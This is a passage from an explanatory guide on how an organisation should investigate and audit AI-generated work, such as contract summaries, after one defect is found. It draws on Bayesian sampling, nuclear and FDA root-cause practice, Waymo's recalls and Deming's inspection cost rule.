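One defect in 100 checks doesn't change either company's estimate, because both expected one in a hundred. If the checker reported the defect but not the 99 clean summaries, the first company would think its defect rate was ten times as high as the evidence warrants. One defect in 1,000 checks lowers both companies' estimates. The company with the weaker opinion revises its estimate more in either direction. In a sample of 100, each additional defect raises its forecast for the other 9,900 summaries by 90 defects, compared with 9 for the company with the stronger opinion.

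These figures apply to random checks. But users find many of the errors, and then nobody knows how many summaries people read without finding one. Suppose users have relied on 1,000 summaries and report one in ten of the defects they find. The chance of at least one complaint is 63% if the defect rate is 1%, and practically 100% if it is 10%. At least one complaint is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely at the higher rate, whereas a defect in one randomly chosen summary is ten times as likely.

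The number of complaints is much more informative. At a 10% defect rate, those users should have sent in about ten complaints, and the chance of exactly one is about 1 in 2,300. At a 1% rate it is 37%. A single complaint from a large readership is evidence that the defect rate is not high. This argument only works if the company has received only one complaint, so it should first search the support tickets and the account managers' inboxes. It also needs a rough estimate of how often users notice and report a defect. If the complaint came from the first person to read any of the summaries, it is much closer to a random check.

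Checking the riskiest work first can make the overall error rate look too high. Suppose 100 of 10,000 contracts contain an unusual notice clause that the model misreads 30% of the time. A reviewer who starts with those 100 should expect about three bad summaries in the first ten. Applying that 30% to all 10,000 would predict 3,000 defects, although the clause accounts for only about 30. The reviewer has learned little about the contracts without the clause. By the same logic, ten clean summaries from the riskiest contracts are more reassuring than ten picked at random, provided that the reviewer was right about which contracts were risky.

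Sampling standards often state risk as the chance that a lot with a given defect rate will pass inspection. Göb and colleagues point out that this helps to design an inspection but can't be used to interpret one, because the inspector doesn't know the true defect rate. A company that has found a defect needs the probability that the defect rate is high given what its checks found, and it can't calculate that without assuming how likely a high rate was before the checks.

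### A long clean record and a sudden change

The beta-binomial model treats p as a fixed number that the company doesn't know. Under that assumption, a long clean record outweighs a single new defect. But if something has changed since the record began, the old checks are evidence about a different p. For example, if the supplier replaced the model between March and April, the company can't rely on clean summaries from March to judge those made in April.

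In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on his blog, manufacturing consultant Michel Baudin describes a factory that receives 1,000 parts a day from a supplier. Only 3 of the last million parts were defective. Baudin would treat any defect in today's delivery as strong evidence that the supplier's process has changed, and would inspect every incoming part until the problem was solved.

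That conclusion may be premature. By Baudin's own figures, a defective part should turn up about once a year even if nothing changes. How strongly a defect suggests a breakdown depends on how often the process breaks down. Suppose a breakdown starts on one day in 1,000 and makes a defect in that day's delivery almost certain, while a normal day has a 0.3% chance of one. When a defect turns up, the chance of a breakdown is about 25% (0.001 against 0.999 × 0.003). That is easily enough to justify calling the supplier, but the defect is still more likely to be bad luck.

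Statisticians who worked with factory data knew that breakdowns need separate treatment. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, reports that a beta-binomial describes most real distributions of lot quality rather well. Hald excludes lots produced while a process is out of control, treating them as outliers.

With AI-generated work, much of an organisation's worry is about outliers, such as when a corrupted source file or a bad edit to a prompt sends the process out of control. If the company estimates a and b from six uneventful months, the estimates will reflect ordinary variation and give far too little weight to the chance that a template suddenly ruins hundreds of summaries.

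Language models' errors can be similarly lopsided. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) examined how many models in a group judge the same item correctly. The counts had two peaks, near the extremes, where a binomial distribution would have one. Most of the models were right together or wrong together. A mixture of beta-binomials can describe such data because it lets items come from quite different distributions.

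### A slip or a shared cause

The contract company can get a useful estimate from an even simpler mixture, in which the wrong notice period was either a one-off slip or the result of a shared cause in the template. Suppose the company gives the shared cause a probability of 0.2 and thinks it would have caused defects in 30% of that template's 2,000 summaries, or about 600. The expected number of further defects is 0.2 × 600 = 120, although the most likely number is zero.

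An employee now reads ten more summaries from the same template, picked at random, and all ten are right. If the error was a slip, that result was certain. If there is a shared cause, its probability was 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. Bayes' rule, which reweights each explanation by how well it predicted the evidence, gives

P(shared cause) = (0.2 × 0.7¹⁰) / (0.2 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.007

Suppose the employee had instead picked the ten from all 10,000 summaries. The shared cause would affect only 6% of those, so ten clean summaries would have a probability of 0.94¹⁰, or about 0.54, even if it existed. The calculation becomes

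P(shared cause) = (0.2 × 0.94¹⁰) / (0.2 × 0.94¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.12

Both sets of checks cost $100. The first cuts the expected number of further defects from 120 to about 4, the second only to about 71. On average, eight of the ten summaries in the second set come from templates that were never suspected.

This model leaves out defects with other causes, and it assumes that the employee notices every error. Leaving out the other defects makes almost no difference when the checks are clean, but a large one when a check finds a defect. If ordinary slips spoil 1% of summaries, ten clean checks in the template still lower the probability of a shared cause to about 0.007. In the simple model, any further defect proves that there is a shared cause. With the 1% of slips included, one defect in the ten checks raises the probability only from 0.2 to 0.24, while two raise it to 0.93.

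The company can learn more from a defect by considering what kind it is. Wrong notice periods are a small share of ordinary slips. If they occur by chance in 1 summary in 1,000, a second wrong notice period among the ten checks raises the probability of a shared cause to about 0.75. The company can learn almost nothing about notice periods from a misspelt name.

A milder shared cause is much harder to rule out. If the template fails on 5% of its contracts instead of 30%, ten checks have a 60% chance of missing the fault, and ten clean results lower the probability of a shared cause only from 0.2 to 0.13. Before calling the error a one-off, the company should therefore ask how large a fault its checks could have missed.

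### Where the starting numbers come from

Göb and colleagues object to arbitrary guesses for a and b. They would estimate both from past samples of the same process or, if there are no reliable records, from structured interviews with experts. For processes with very low defect rates, they suggest setting a = 1, so the expert has to supply only one more number. An expected rate of 1% then gives b = 99. This implies about a 5% chance that the true rate is above 3%, which the expert can accept or reject. If the expert accepts it, ρ is about 0.01, and a defect in the first summary checked doubles the expected rate to 2%.

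Treating all defect rates as equally likely (a = b = 1) is a poor choice here, even though it sounds more neutral. It means expecting half of the summaries to be defective before reading any. If the first one checked had a defect, that expectation would rise to two-thirds.

With enough audit records, the company can fit a and b to its own data. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) did this for AI models that attempt the same prompts repeatedly. They recorded the number of attempts and successes for each prompt, then chose the values of a and b that made those counts most probable. The number of attempts can differ between prompts, which suits audit records because employees rarely check the same number of summaries in every batch.

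Two later papers applied the idea to repeated answers from language models. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) estimated a separate a and b for each model from 57 problems, and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) used ten answers to each of 1,400 questions at several limits on answer length. The company can use the same method, with batches in place of questions and defects in place of successes, but it would need its own numbers because variation between exam questions may not resemble variation between batches of contract summaries. Collecting enough defects will take time, since ten checks in each of its 200 batches would cost $20,000 and, at a 1% defect rate, find only about 20.

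The 0.2 in the two-cause model could come from a log of earlier errors. If the company investigated its last 50 defects and traced 10 to a shared cause, 0.2 is a reasonable starting estimate. But if past investigators repaired each error without looking for a cause, they will have logged most errors as "slips", and 0.2 would be too low.

A company could also start from how often templates are faulty. Suppose ordinary slips spoil 1% of summaries, and one template in 120 has a fault that spoils 30% of its summaries. A randomly chosen summary then has a 0.01 chance of an ordinary slip and a 0.3/120 = 0.0025 chance of a template error. Of the defects that random checks find, 0.0025/0.0125, or one in five, come from a faulty template. Even if few templates are faulty, they can account for a sizeable share of the errors people find, because each fault produces so many. A company with five templates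 can't measure a frequency of one in 120, so it would have to take the figure from a larger organisation or rely on judgement.

The starting probability matters less when the checks are well placed. A pessimist who starts at 0.5 ends at about 0.03 after ten clean checks in the suspect template, but only at 0.35 if the ten checks are spread across all 10,000 summaries.

However, the checks have to be in the right place. If a damaged file spoiled the whole batch of 50 that contained the faulty summary, ten random checks among all the summaries using the same template would have a 78% chance of missing that batch. Reading one other summary from the batch would expose the fault for $10.

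## Tracing the cause and finding which work is suspect

The contract company can't choose its next checks well until it has some idea of what went wrong. Finding out may take days, and in the meantime clients rely on the existing summaries while the software adds new ones. So before looking for the cause, the company needs to stop any use that could do harm.

### The first steps

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, did this after a single incident on 20 April 2026, when one of its empty cars detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing to the US road-safety regulator, the company restricted service that same day at times and places where faster roads might flood. Four days later, before its engineers had a permanent fix, it decided to recall all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles. The contract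 company could be just as selective by pausing the template and telling staff to look up notice periods in the contracts themselves, while they keep using the rest of each summary.

Next, before anyone repairs the faulty summary, someone should save it as it was found, with its prompt, source files and logs. Inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use *Inspection Procedure 95001* (2026) to judge how well a power plant's operator has investigated a safety problem. They expect the operator to collect data promptly and keep the evidence intact. With AI-generated work, routine events can destroy evidence. The employee who finds the wrong notice period may correct it in place, the logs may expire after 30 days, or the supplier may retire the model version.

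The company can then try to reproduce the defect by rerunning the job several times with the same model version, prompt and files.

The company also has to ask why nobody caught the error. Under the NRC's procedure, if the regulator finds a problem first, the operator should explain why its own peer review, supervision and testing did not. It should also establish when the problem began and whether anyone had an earlier chance to correct it. The reason the error was missed may cast doubt on a different group of artifacts than the error itself does. Suppose a reviewer approved the faulty summary without opening the contract, and did the same with 400 others from all five templates. Those 400 aren't necessarily wrong, but the company can no longer count them as checked.

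A *root cause* is the most basic reason for a failure. The NRC has four tests for one: the problem would not have happened without it, correcting it will stop the problem from recurring, correcting it will also prevent similar problems, and the operator can realistically correct it. The NRC also warns against calling something a cause when it only renames the effect. For example, "the model hallucinated" only renames the fact that the model made something up. "The template told the model to state every period in days" is a much better candidate, because the company can delete the instruction and see whether the error goes away.

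### Extent of condition and extent of cause

Nuclear investigators ask two questions about how far a problem reaches. *Extent of condition* is how widely the same fault, such as a failed valve or an inadequate procedure, exists elsewhere. *Extent of cause* is how widely the root cause may have produced other weaknesses, which may look quite different.

The NRC illustrates extent of cause with a plant where staff found that a safety injection system, which supplies emergency cooling water to the reactor, was misaligned. Checking only safety injection equipment would have missed the risk to other systems, but the fire protection staff realised that their own equipment could have the same problem because both systems used the same tagging and alignment method. They asked for changes to the fire suppression procedure and trained everyone in the department.

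At the contract company, checking the extent of condition means finding which other summaries give the wrong notice period. If the error came from the template's instruction to use days, checking the extent of cause means looking for other errors that instruction could have caused. It may have changed payment terms and warranty periods, including in summaries whose notice periods are right. An employee may also have copied the instruction into a template for another kind of document.

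Paradies (2022), in *Extent of Cause … Extent of Condition*, gives an example from wind power. A B53 turbine blade failed in service, and a second B53 failed in much the same way before investigators had found the cause. The manufacturer found that 700 turbines had B53 blades and asked their owners to curtail their use. This response to the extent of condition did not depend on knowing the cause.

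The manufacturer limited its request to the B53, although both failures involved an adhesive bond where the blade attaches. Paradies asks whether other blades with similar bonds should also have come under suspicion. The narrow choice turned out to be right, though nobody could have known that at the outset. The investigation traced the failures to a manufacturing process fairly peculiar to the B53, so the manufacturer could have those blades inspected, repair any that were coming apart and add safeguards to the process. Paradies asks "How similar is similar?" and says the answer depends on engineering judgement and how much harm another failure would do.

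EFCOG's *Extent Of Condition Evaluations* (2006), a white paper by contractors who run nuclear sites for the US Department of Energy, recommends looking more widely if the fault has occurred before, could do serious harm, or arose in an activity that other parts of the site share. For example, if a worker misuses a respirator in the only building that has respirators, the problem may be limited to that building, but it probably isn't if the worker was badly trained and people all over the site had the same training.

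EFCOG also warns against treating the investigation as a fixed sequence. Suppose an electrical fault leads inspectors to one piece of equipment that hasn't been kept up to current standards. They look for other examples and find many, which suggests that the problem is the site's maintenance rules rather than one technician. Here the search for repeats reveals the cause. The contract company should likewise expect to go back and forth between tracing the cause and looking for repeats.

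United States regulations require drug manufacturers to look beyond a failed batch. Under 21 CFR 211.192, *Production record review*, a manufacturer must thoroughly investigate any batch that fails any of its specifications, "whether or not the batch has already been distributed". The investigation must extend to other batches of the same drug, and to other drugs, that "may have been associated" with the failure. The manufacturer must also keep a written record of its conclusions and follow-up.

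The words "may have been" set a low threshold, since the manufacturer must investigate another product even without proof of a connection. But it doesn't have to investigate every drug in the factory, only those with a possible link. The rule also applies to unexplained discrepancies in the production records, such as a batch that yields more tablets than its ingredients should allow. Similar discrepancies can appear in an AI pipeline. If a batch of 50 contracts produces 47 summaries, or summaries half the usual length, the company has a reason to investigate before any client complains.

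### The Waymo school-bus recall

One Waymo recall involved a fault in AI software that thousands of vehicles shared, and the public documents are unusually detailed. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In September 2025, someone in Atlanta filmed a driverless Waymo car stopping for such a bus and then driving around it while students were getting off.

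The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation because of that one media report. Its investigators reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had very probably happened already, since Waymo's cars covered about two million miles a week. Such incidents had indeed happened in Austin, Texas, where the school district had cameras on its buses but its drivers had reported nothing. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district found the violations when the Atlanta incident prompted it to review its footage.

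Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to the combined effect of older software features and a later change. The software had long included features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses, and these had not caused the fault before. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, a change made for another purpose. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

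Waymo owns the cars and knows which software each one runs, so it could define the suspect set exactly. The recall covers software from the 20 August release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. All 3,067 vehicles that could drive without a human had run that software, so the dates didn't rule out any vehicles, but they did limit the period in which this fault could have caused an incident.

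The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November and decided on a recall on 2 December. It knew of no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November.

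A violation reported after a fix may mean that the fix failed or that the car hadn't received it yet. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, and the district concluded that the updates weren't working. However, NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* dates the latest violation to 14 November, and Waymo didn't finish installing the updates until the 17th. Some or all of the cars in those five violations may still have had the old software. The district couldn't tell whether the fix had failed without knowing which version each car was running.

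The August fault can't explain an incident on 12 January 2026. According to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Even a perfect repair of the August fault would not have prevented this, but an investigator who counted only the symptom would have called it a recurrence.

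The original recall may also have left out other causes. By mid-November, Austin had counted 19 violations and Atlanta six, while Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. Different record-keeping may explain part of the gap. But some videos NewsNation describes show cars passing a bus's first stop arm before stopping, whereas the recall concerns cars that had stopped or were stopping and then moved off. Atlanta's count starts in May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If any of those six incidents happened before 20 August, the new prediction method can't have caused it.

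When a company resumes work after a narrow fix, the same kind of failure can recur, as it did before Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. In some cases the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, a problem that better handling of closure signs would not fix. This time Waymo kept the restrictions until it had found the root causes. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

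### What "100% defective" means

In the school-bus filing, Waymo put the estimated share of vehicles with the defect at 100%. Yet almost every trip in those vehicles went normally. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 14 million miles between the first and last of the 12 citations, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. (Many buses have no camera, so the cars probably passed more of them than that.)

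The two figures measure different things. Every vehicle carried the faulty software and needed the fix, but the fault showed only when a car met a stopped school bus and the software wrongly judged that it was in the way. Miles are also a poor denominator, because most involve no school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, and that count would give a much more useful rate.

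If the contract company's template fails only on an unusual clause, the company has to correct the template for all future work but repair perhaps only 100 of its 2,000 existing summaries. An executive might throw away the 1,900 good summaries after hearing that the template is "100% defective", or keep using the template after hearing that 95% of its output is fine.

For AI-written code, the written definition of a defect should include faults that haven't yet caused a failure. An error in text, such as a wrong notice period, is already on the page, but a program can contain a fault that does nothing until a rare input arrives, as the Waymo software did. If the definition leaves out such faults, an auditor may pass a hundred code changes that will all fail on the same day, such as 29 February.

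### Records and reruns

Waymo could limit its suspect set by date because it knew what had changed and when. NHTSA's letter requesting Waymo's evidence, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), is a good model for what to record. For every incident, NHTSA asked for the time and place, any help from a remote human, and the software version in enough detail to distinguish one update from the next. It also asked for a dated list of relevant changes, with the version before and after each change, the vehicles that received it, and the reason for it.

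An organisation that uses AI can store most of the equivalent information automatically.

| Record to keep for each artifact | How it helps an investigator |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Separates work from before and after a supplier's update |
| Full prompt, with the template's revision number | Finds everything made with a faulty instruction |
| Source files and any documents the software retrieved | Traces a damaged file or an out-of-date glossary |
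| Calls to tools, and the results | Shows whether the model or the date converter made the mistake |
| Date, time and batch number | Groups work from the same run and lines it up with known changes |
| Reviewer, and what the reviewer compared | Shows which artifacts had a real check |
| Later edits, and who received copies | Lets the organisation correct every copy |

A product's brand name is not enough for the first row, because a supplier can replace the model behind it without changing the name. The company also can't fill the gaps by asking the model why it made a mistake. The model will usually give a plausible answer, but this is newly generated text and may be unrelated to what happened in the original run.

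With these records, the company can rerun the faulty job and change one factor at a time. Suppose it runs the job 20 times under each of the following conditions. The results are invented.

| What the company changed | Wrong notice periods in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 |
| A cleaner scan of the contract | 15 |
| No glossary | 12 |
| The previous model version | 13 |
| A different template | 1 |

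The template is clearly involved. The other differences are small enough to be chance, since two sets of 20 runs under identical conditions would often differ by two or three errors at this error rate. A single rerun per condition would have been nearly useless, because the original settings give a correct answer 30% of the time. Each change that had no effect would therefore have had about a 30% chance of appearing to fix the problem.

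The company can now test the template line by line in the same way, but it doesn't have to go in order. *Change analysis*, one of the methods on the NRC's list, looks for what has changed since the job last went well. If the template produced correct notice periods in March and wrong ones in April, the company should start with the lines that someone edited in between.

Changing one factor at a time can mislead when a fault occurs only if two factors are present. The Waymo fault needed both the older feature and the new prediction method, so removing either would have stopped it. An engineer who tested only the prediction method might have blamed it alone and missed the role of the older feature, which could cause trouble again after a later change. If an AI error needs both a certain template and a certain model version, only work made with both is suspect.

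The opposite case, where either of two factors is enough to cause the error, is worse because removing them one at a time can wrongly rule out both. Suppose the template and the glossary each tell the model to state periods in days. Removing either instruction leaves the other in place, so the error persists and a hasty investigator concludes that neither matters. The investigator can avoid this mistake by starting from a bare setup that gives the right answer and adding each suspected factor separately. Either instruction will then produce the error by itself.

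### When records are missing

If the company never recorded which template produced each summary, it can't rule any summary out. Its suspect set grows from 2,000 summaries to 10,000, and reading them all costs $80,000 more. Avoiding that expense is a decent reason to log the template used for each summary.

The company can often reconstruct part of the record. Templates often leave traces in the output, such as a standard heading or a fixed order of topics. The supplier's invoices may show the dates of large runs, and its release notes may show when the model changed. The company can test these clues on summaries whose origin it knows. If a heading correctly identifies the template in 200 out of 200 known cases, the company can reasonably use it to sort the rest.

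Some artifacts will remain unplaced, and these belong in the suspect set until someone shows otherwise. If 300 summaries have no template on record and no heading that identifies it, reading them adds $3,000 to the cost. These summaries may not be typical of the others. Their records may be missing because a batch crashed and an employee finished it by hand, which could also have caused errors.

The same caution applies if the original model is no longer available. If a newer version gives the right notice period every time, that shows it is better at this job, but not whether the old error was a one-off. The saved outputs are the best remaining evidence. The company can read more summaries that the old version made under the same conditions, then use the two-cause calculation from the previous section to work out how far those readings lower the chance of a shared cause.

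### Nested suspect sets

Each possible cause of the wrong notice period makes a different set of summaries suspect, and each set lies inside the next. Suppose the company had finished 24 of the template's 40 batches when the supplier updated the model, and the faulty summary came from one of the 16 later batches, which together hold 800 summaries. The last column gives a discovery that would show that each set is too small.

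| Suspected cause | Suspect set | Cost of reading the others | Discovery that would widen the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blurred scan of one contract | 1 summary | $0 | The same error in another summary from the batch |
| A damaged batch file | 50 summaries | $490 | The same error in another batch |
| The template combined with the new model version | 800 summaries | $7,990 | The same error in the template's earlier batches |
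| The template alone | 2,000 summaries | $19,990 | The same error under another template |
| The model's reading of notice clauses | 10,000 summaries | $99,990 | The same error in other documents that the model wrote |

The last column also suggests where to look first. If the company thinks the template fails only with the new model version, reading more of the 800 suspect summaries can show how common the error is, but not whether it is limited to them. To check that, the company has to read some summaries from just outside that set, such as those the template produced shortly before the update. Finding even one wrong notice period of the same kind there would be a strong reason to move to the larger set.

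Some groupings cut across the nested sets. If only the unusual notice clause triggers the error, just 100 of the template's summaries are at risk, and reading the other 99 costs $990. The saving depends on a text search finding the clause and on other clauses being safe. Checking a few contracts without the clause would test the second assumption.

The error may also have spread beyond the summaries. If someone used them to fill a calendar of renewal dates, each wrong notice period has produced a wrong date, and correcting the summary doesn't fix the calendar. An extent-of-cause review should check work that relied on the defective output as well as work that resembles it.

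### Closing the case

Recall regulators have worked out what a company must do before it can call a problem solved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first sorts recalls by hazard. In a Class I recall, the product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. In Class II, the likely harm is temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote. In Class III, the product is unlikely to harm anyone.

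The FDA's recall rules also provide for *effectiveness checks*, in which the recalling company asks recipients of the product whether they got the notice and acted on it. Depending on the recall, it may have to contact all of them, 10%, 2% or none. The contract company could do something similar on a small scale. If a wrong notice period could make a client miss a deadline next month, it should call everyone who received that summary. If the error is a misspelt street name, it can just correct the file.

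An effectiveness check in this sense shows that a correction has arrived, but not that it works. By 17 November 2025, Waymo's school-bus fix had reached every affected vehicle. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December the Austin district lent the company seven buses and a parking lot, where Waymo tested two cars for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, and the total for the school year had reached 24 by mid-January. The test may not have recreated the traffic in which the cars went wrong. Even if it had, four hours was probably too short to reveal a fault that appears once in hundreds of encounters.

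The number of summaries the company needs to test depends on how often the old fault appeared. If the template failed on 5% of contracts, the company would need 59 clean summaries of randomly chosen contracts to be reasonably confident of an improvement, because an unimproved template would pass that test about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). It needs far fewer if it chooses contracts that went wrong before. If those fail in 70% of runs, an unimproved template would get three in a row right only about 3% of the time.

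But testing only the old failures would miss any new fault the correction introduced. The company should also run the corrected template on ordinary contracts whose summaries a reviewer has already confirmed, and compare the new summaries with the confirmed ones. Waymo's August release shows why this matters, since a change to one part of the software made a harmless feature in another part dangerous. Checking for new faults takes more work than testing the fix. To rule out a new fault that affects 1% of contracts, with the same 5% risk of missing it, the company needs 299 clean summaries, which cost $2,990 to check.

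A temporary measure isn't enough to close the case. After the flooded-road recall, NHTSA accepted that Waymo had already restricted its service but still required an amended report describing the final remedy. The NRC expects operators to decide in advance how they will measure whether a correction has worked. In more serious cases, its inspectors follow *Inspection Procedure 95002* (2021) and sample the operator's extent-of-condition and extent-of-cause reviews themselves, rather than relying on the operator's account of how far a problem reached. At the contract company, someone who didn't write the template could reread a few of the summaries that the investigation cleared.

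The school-bus case reopened almost a year after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began a *recall query* covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency said most of the incidents happened after November 2025. The 25 violations in the early counts from Austin and Atlanta all took place by 14 November, so the agency presumably knows of many others.

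Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is substantial evidence of improvement. Austin alone recorded 1.5 violations a week in the autumn of 2025, and at that rate the chance of ten school weeks without a violation is about 3 in 10 million. But a citation requires a camera and an authority that issues fines, so some incidents may have gone unpunished. A lower rate also does not show which correction worked, because Waymo may have changed how its human assistants answer as well as its software.

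## Choosing between a repair, a targeted audit and a full audit

Reading the other suspect summaries would cost the contract company between $0 and $99,990, depending on the cause. The company can repair only the faulty summary; carry out a *targeted audit* of the suspect set (the artifacts that the suspected cause could have reached) or a sample of it; carry out a *full audit* of all 10,000 summaries; or withdraw the work and produce it again.

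### Deming's all-or-none rule

Deming's rule compares the cost of checking with the cost of missing a defect. Let c be the cost of checking one artifact, L the loss from a defect that nobody catches, and p the defect rate. If the company checks n of its N artifacts, it pays cn for the checks and expects to lose (N − n)pL on the rest:

Total cost = cn + (N − n)pL = NpL + n(c − pL)

Each further check changes the total by the same amount, c − pL. If that amount is negative, the company should keep going until it has checked everything. If it is positive, the company shouldn't start. The dividing line is the *break-even defect rate*:

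Break-even rate = c / L

For the contract company, this is $10/$500, or 2%.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two examples from Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so its break-even rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, yet the company tested them all, wasting about 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 per television. A department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, while a mistake cost $500 to correct later. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store did best to check them all.

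Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems, analysed several manufacturing cases in which the rule called for full inspection, and found that inspection saved money. Deming wanted manufacturers to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of these cases the improvement did not come for years, and full inspection had to continue indefinitely.

The rule assumes one kind of part, a finished product that fails its final test exactly when the part is bad, and available replacements. It also assumes a stable defect rate, so even a factory that chooses "no inspection" must check enough parts to know that the rate hasn't changed. AI-generated work often doesn't meet these assumptions. Contract summaries, for example, have no final test, and their defect rate can change overnight when a supplier updates the model.

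The loss from a missed defect is also hard to estimate. On his blog, Michel Baudin accepts the logic of the rule but points out that damage to a company's reputation makes up most of this loss. If the contract company's loss per missed defect could be anywhere from $250 to $2,000, its break-even rate could be anywhere from 4% to 0.5%. The company may find it easier to judge whether the loss exceeds a threshold. If 1% of summaries are wrong, checking all of them saves money when a missed defect costs more than $1,000.

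Checkers miss defects too. If a checker's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of real defects that the checker finds, each check prevents an expected loss of only spL. The break-even rate becomes

Break-even rate = c / (sL)

A reviewer who finds 80% of defects raises the company's break-even rate to 2.5%, and one who finds half raises it to 4%. If the reviewer also wrongly flags 5% of good summaries, and each false alarm costs $20 to clear up, the cost of a check rises to about $11.

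### Why a few checks usually come first

The all-or-none result holds beyond Deming's examples, for any sampling plan and even for checkers who make mistakes, provided that the artifacts fail independently at a known rate and the costs are additive. Correlated errors violate the independence condition, and the formula does not account for what checking one artifact reveals about the others.

Suppose the first summary that the company checks at random is defective. By the updating formula from earlier, the expected rate for the others rises from μ = 1% to μ + ρ(1 − μ). This exceeds 2% only if

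ρ > (0.02 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.01

With ρ = 0.091, the company should expect about 1,000 more defects, which would cost $500,000, so a full audit for $99,990 is worth the money. With ρ = 0.001, it should expect to lose about $55,000 without an audit, and the audit would cost nearly twice that. A company with a = 1 and b = 99 estimates a defect rate of 1.98%, almost exactly at break-even. It doesn't need a more precise value of ρ, because a few more checks will move the estimate up or down.

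The case for checking first is even stronger when one template is under suspicion. In the two-cause model, the template had a 0.2 chance of a fault that spoils 30% of its summaries. The expected defect rate is therefore 6%, three times break-even, and under Deming's rule the company should read all 2,000 for about $20,000. It can do much better:

| What the company does about the suspect template | Expected cost |
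|---|---|
| Repairs only the summary it knows about | $59,970 |
| Reads the other 1,999 straight away | $19,990 |
| Reads 10 at random, and the rest only if one is defective | about $5,650 |
| Reads 20 at random, and the rest only if one is defective | about $4,200 |

The third figure starts with the $100 for ten checks. These have a 19% chance of finding a defect, in which case the company pays $19,890 to read the rest. There is also a 0.6% chance that the fault exists but all ten summaries are right. The company would then miss about 600 defects, which would cost almost $300,000. Weighted by their probabilities, these two outcomes add about $3,870 and $1,690 to the $100. Checking many more than 20 summaries saves no more money.

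Since a single defect among the ten could also be an ordinary slip, the company should read another ten before committing $20,000.

Checking can save money even where Deming's rule recommends none. If the possible fault spoils only 5% of the template's summaries, the expected defect rate is 1%, which is below break-even, and doing nothing has an expected cost of about $10,000. Reading 59 summaries, and the rest only if one of those is defective, lowers the expected cost to about $4,750.

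Urgency can change which option is best, though less often than people under pressure might think. Checking ten contracts first saves about $14,300 compared with reading them all at once, and the expected harm from the possible fault is about $60,000. Waiting for the ten results is therefore a mistake only if roughly a quarter of that harm would happen in the meantime. If the ten contracts take an afternoon to read, that would require an unusually large number of deadlines to fall on the same day.

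The company can also start the full reading immediately and take the summaries in random order. If 20 reviewers each begin with one summary, those first 20 results serve as the directed checks, and a manager can cancel the rest of the reading if the reviewers find no defects.

### When one error is enough

Ten clean checks are no help if a missed defect could be catastrophic. Suppose a hospital uses AI to summarise patients' allergies, a missed allergy costs $1 million, and each check costs $10. The break-even rate is then 1 in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the hospital would need about 300,000 clean checks, which is probably more than the number of summaries it has. It should check every summary, and should have done so before anyone found an error. The error may still change the hospital's estimate of how much harm a bad summary can do. If the harm is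 irreversible, average cost may also be the wrong measure, because an organisation ruined by one disaster can't make up the loss on later cases.

An error is also enough if the investigation has already shown that its cause reached everything. If all 10,000 summaries used the program that swaps days and months, the company doesn't need to check a sample to learn whether they share the fault. It may still want to check one to estimate how many summaries the fault spoiled, because that affects whether to read them all or produce them again.

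Missing records can also rule out a narrow check. Under the FRC's standard, an auditor who can't test an item must look for another suitable way to test it and, if there isn't one, count it as an error. If the company samples 50 summaries and can't find the contracts for two of them, it could ask the other parties for copies. If that fails, both summaries count as defects, so the defect rate is at least 4%, which is above break-even. If nobody recorded which template produced which summary, the company can't identify a suspect set to target.

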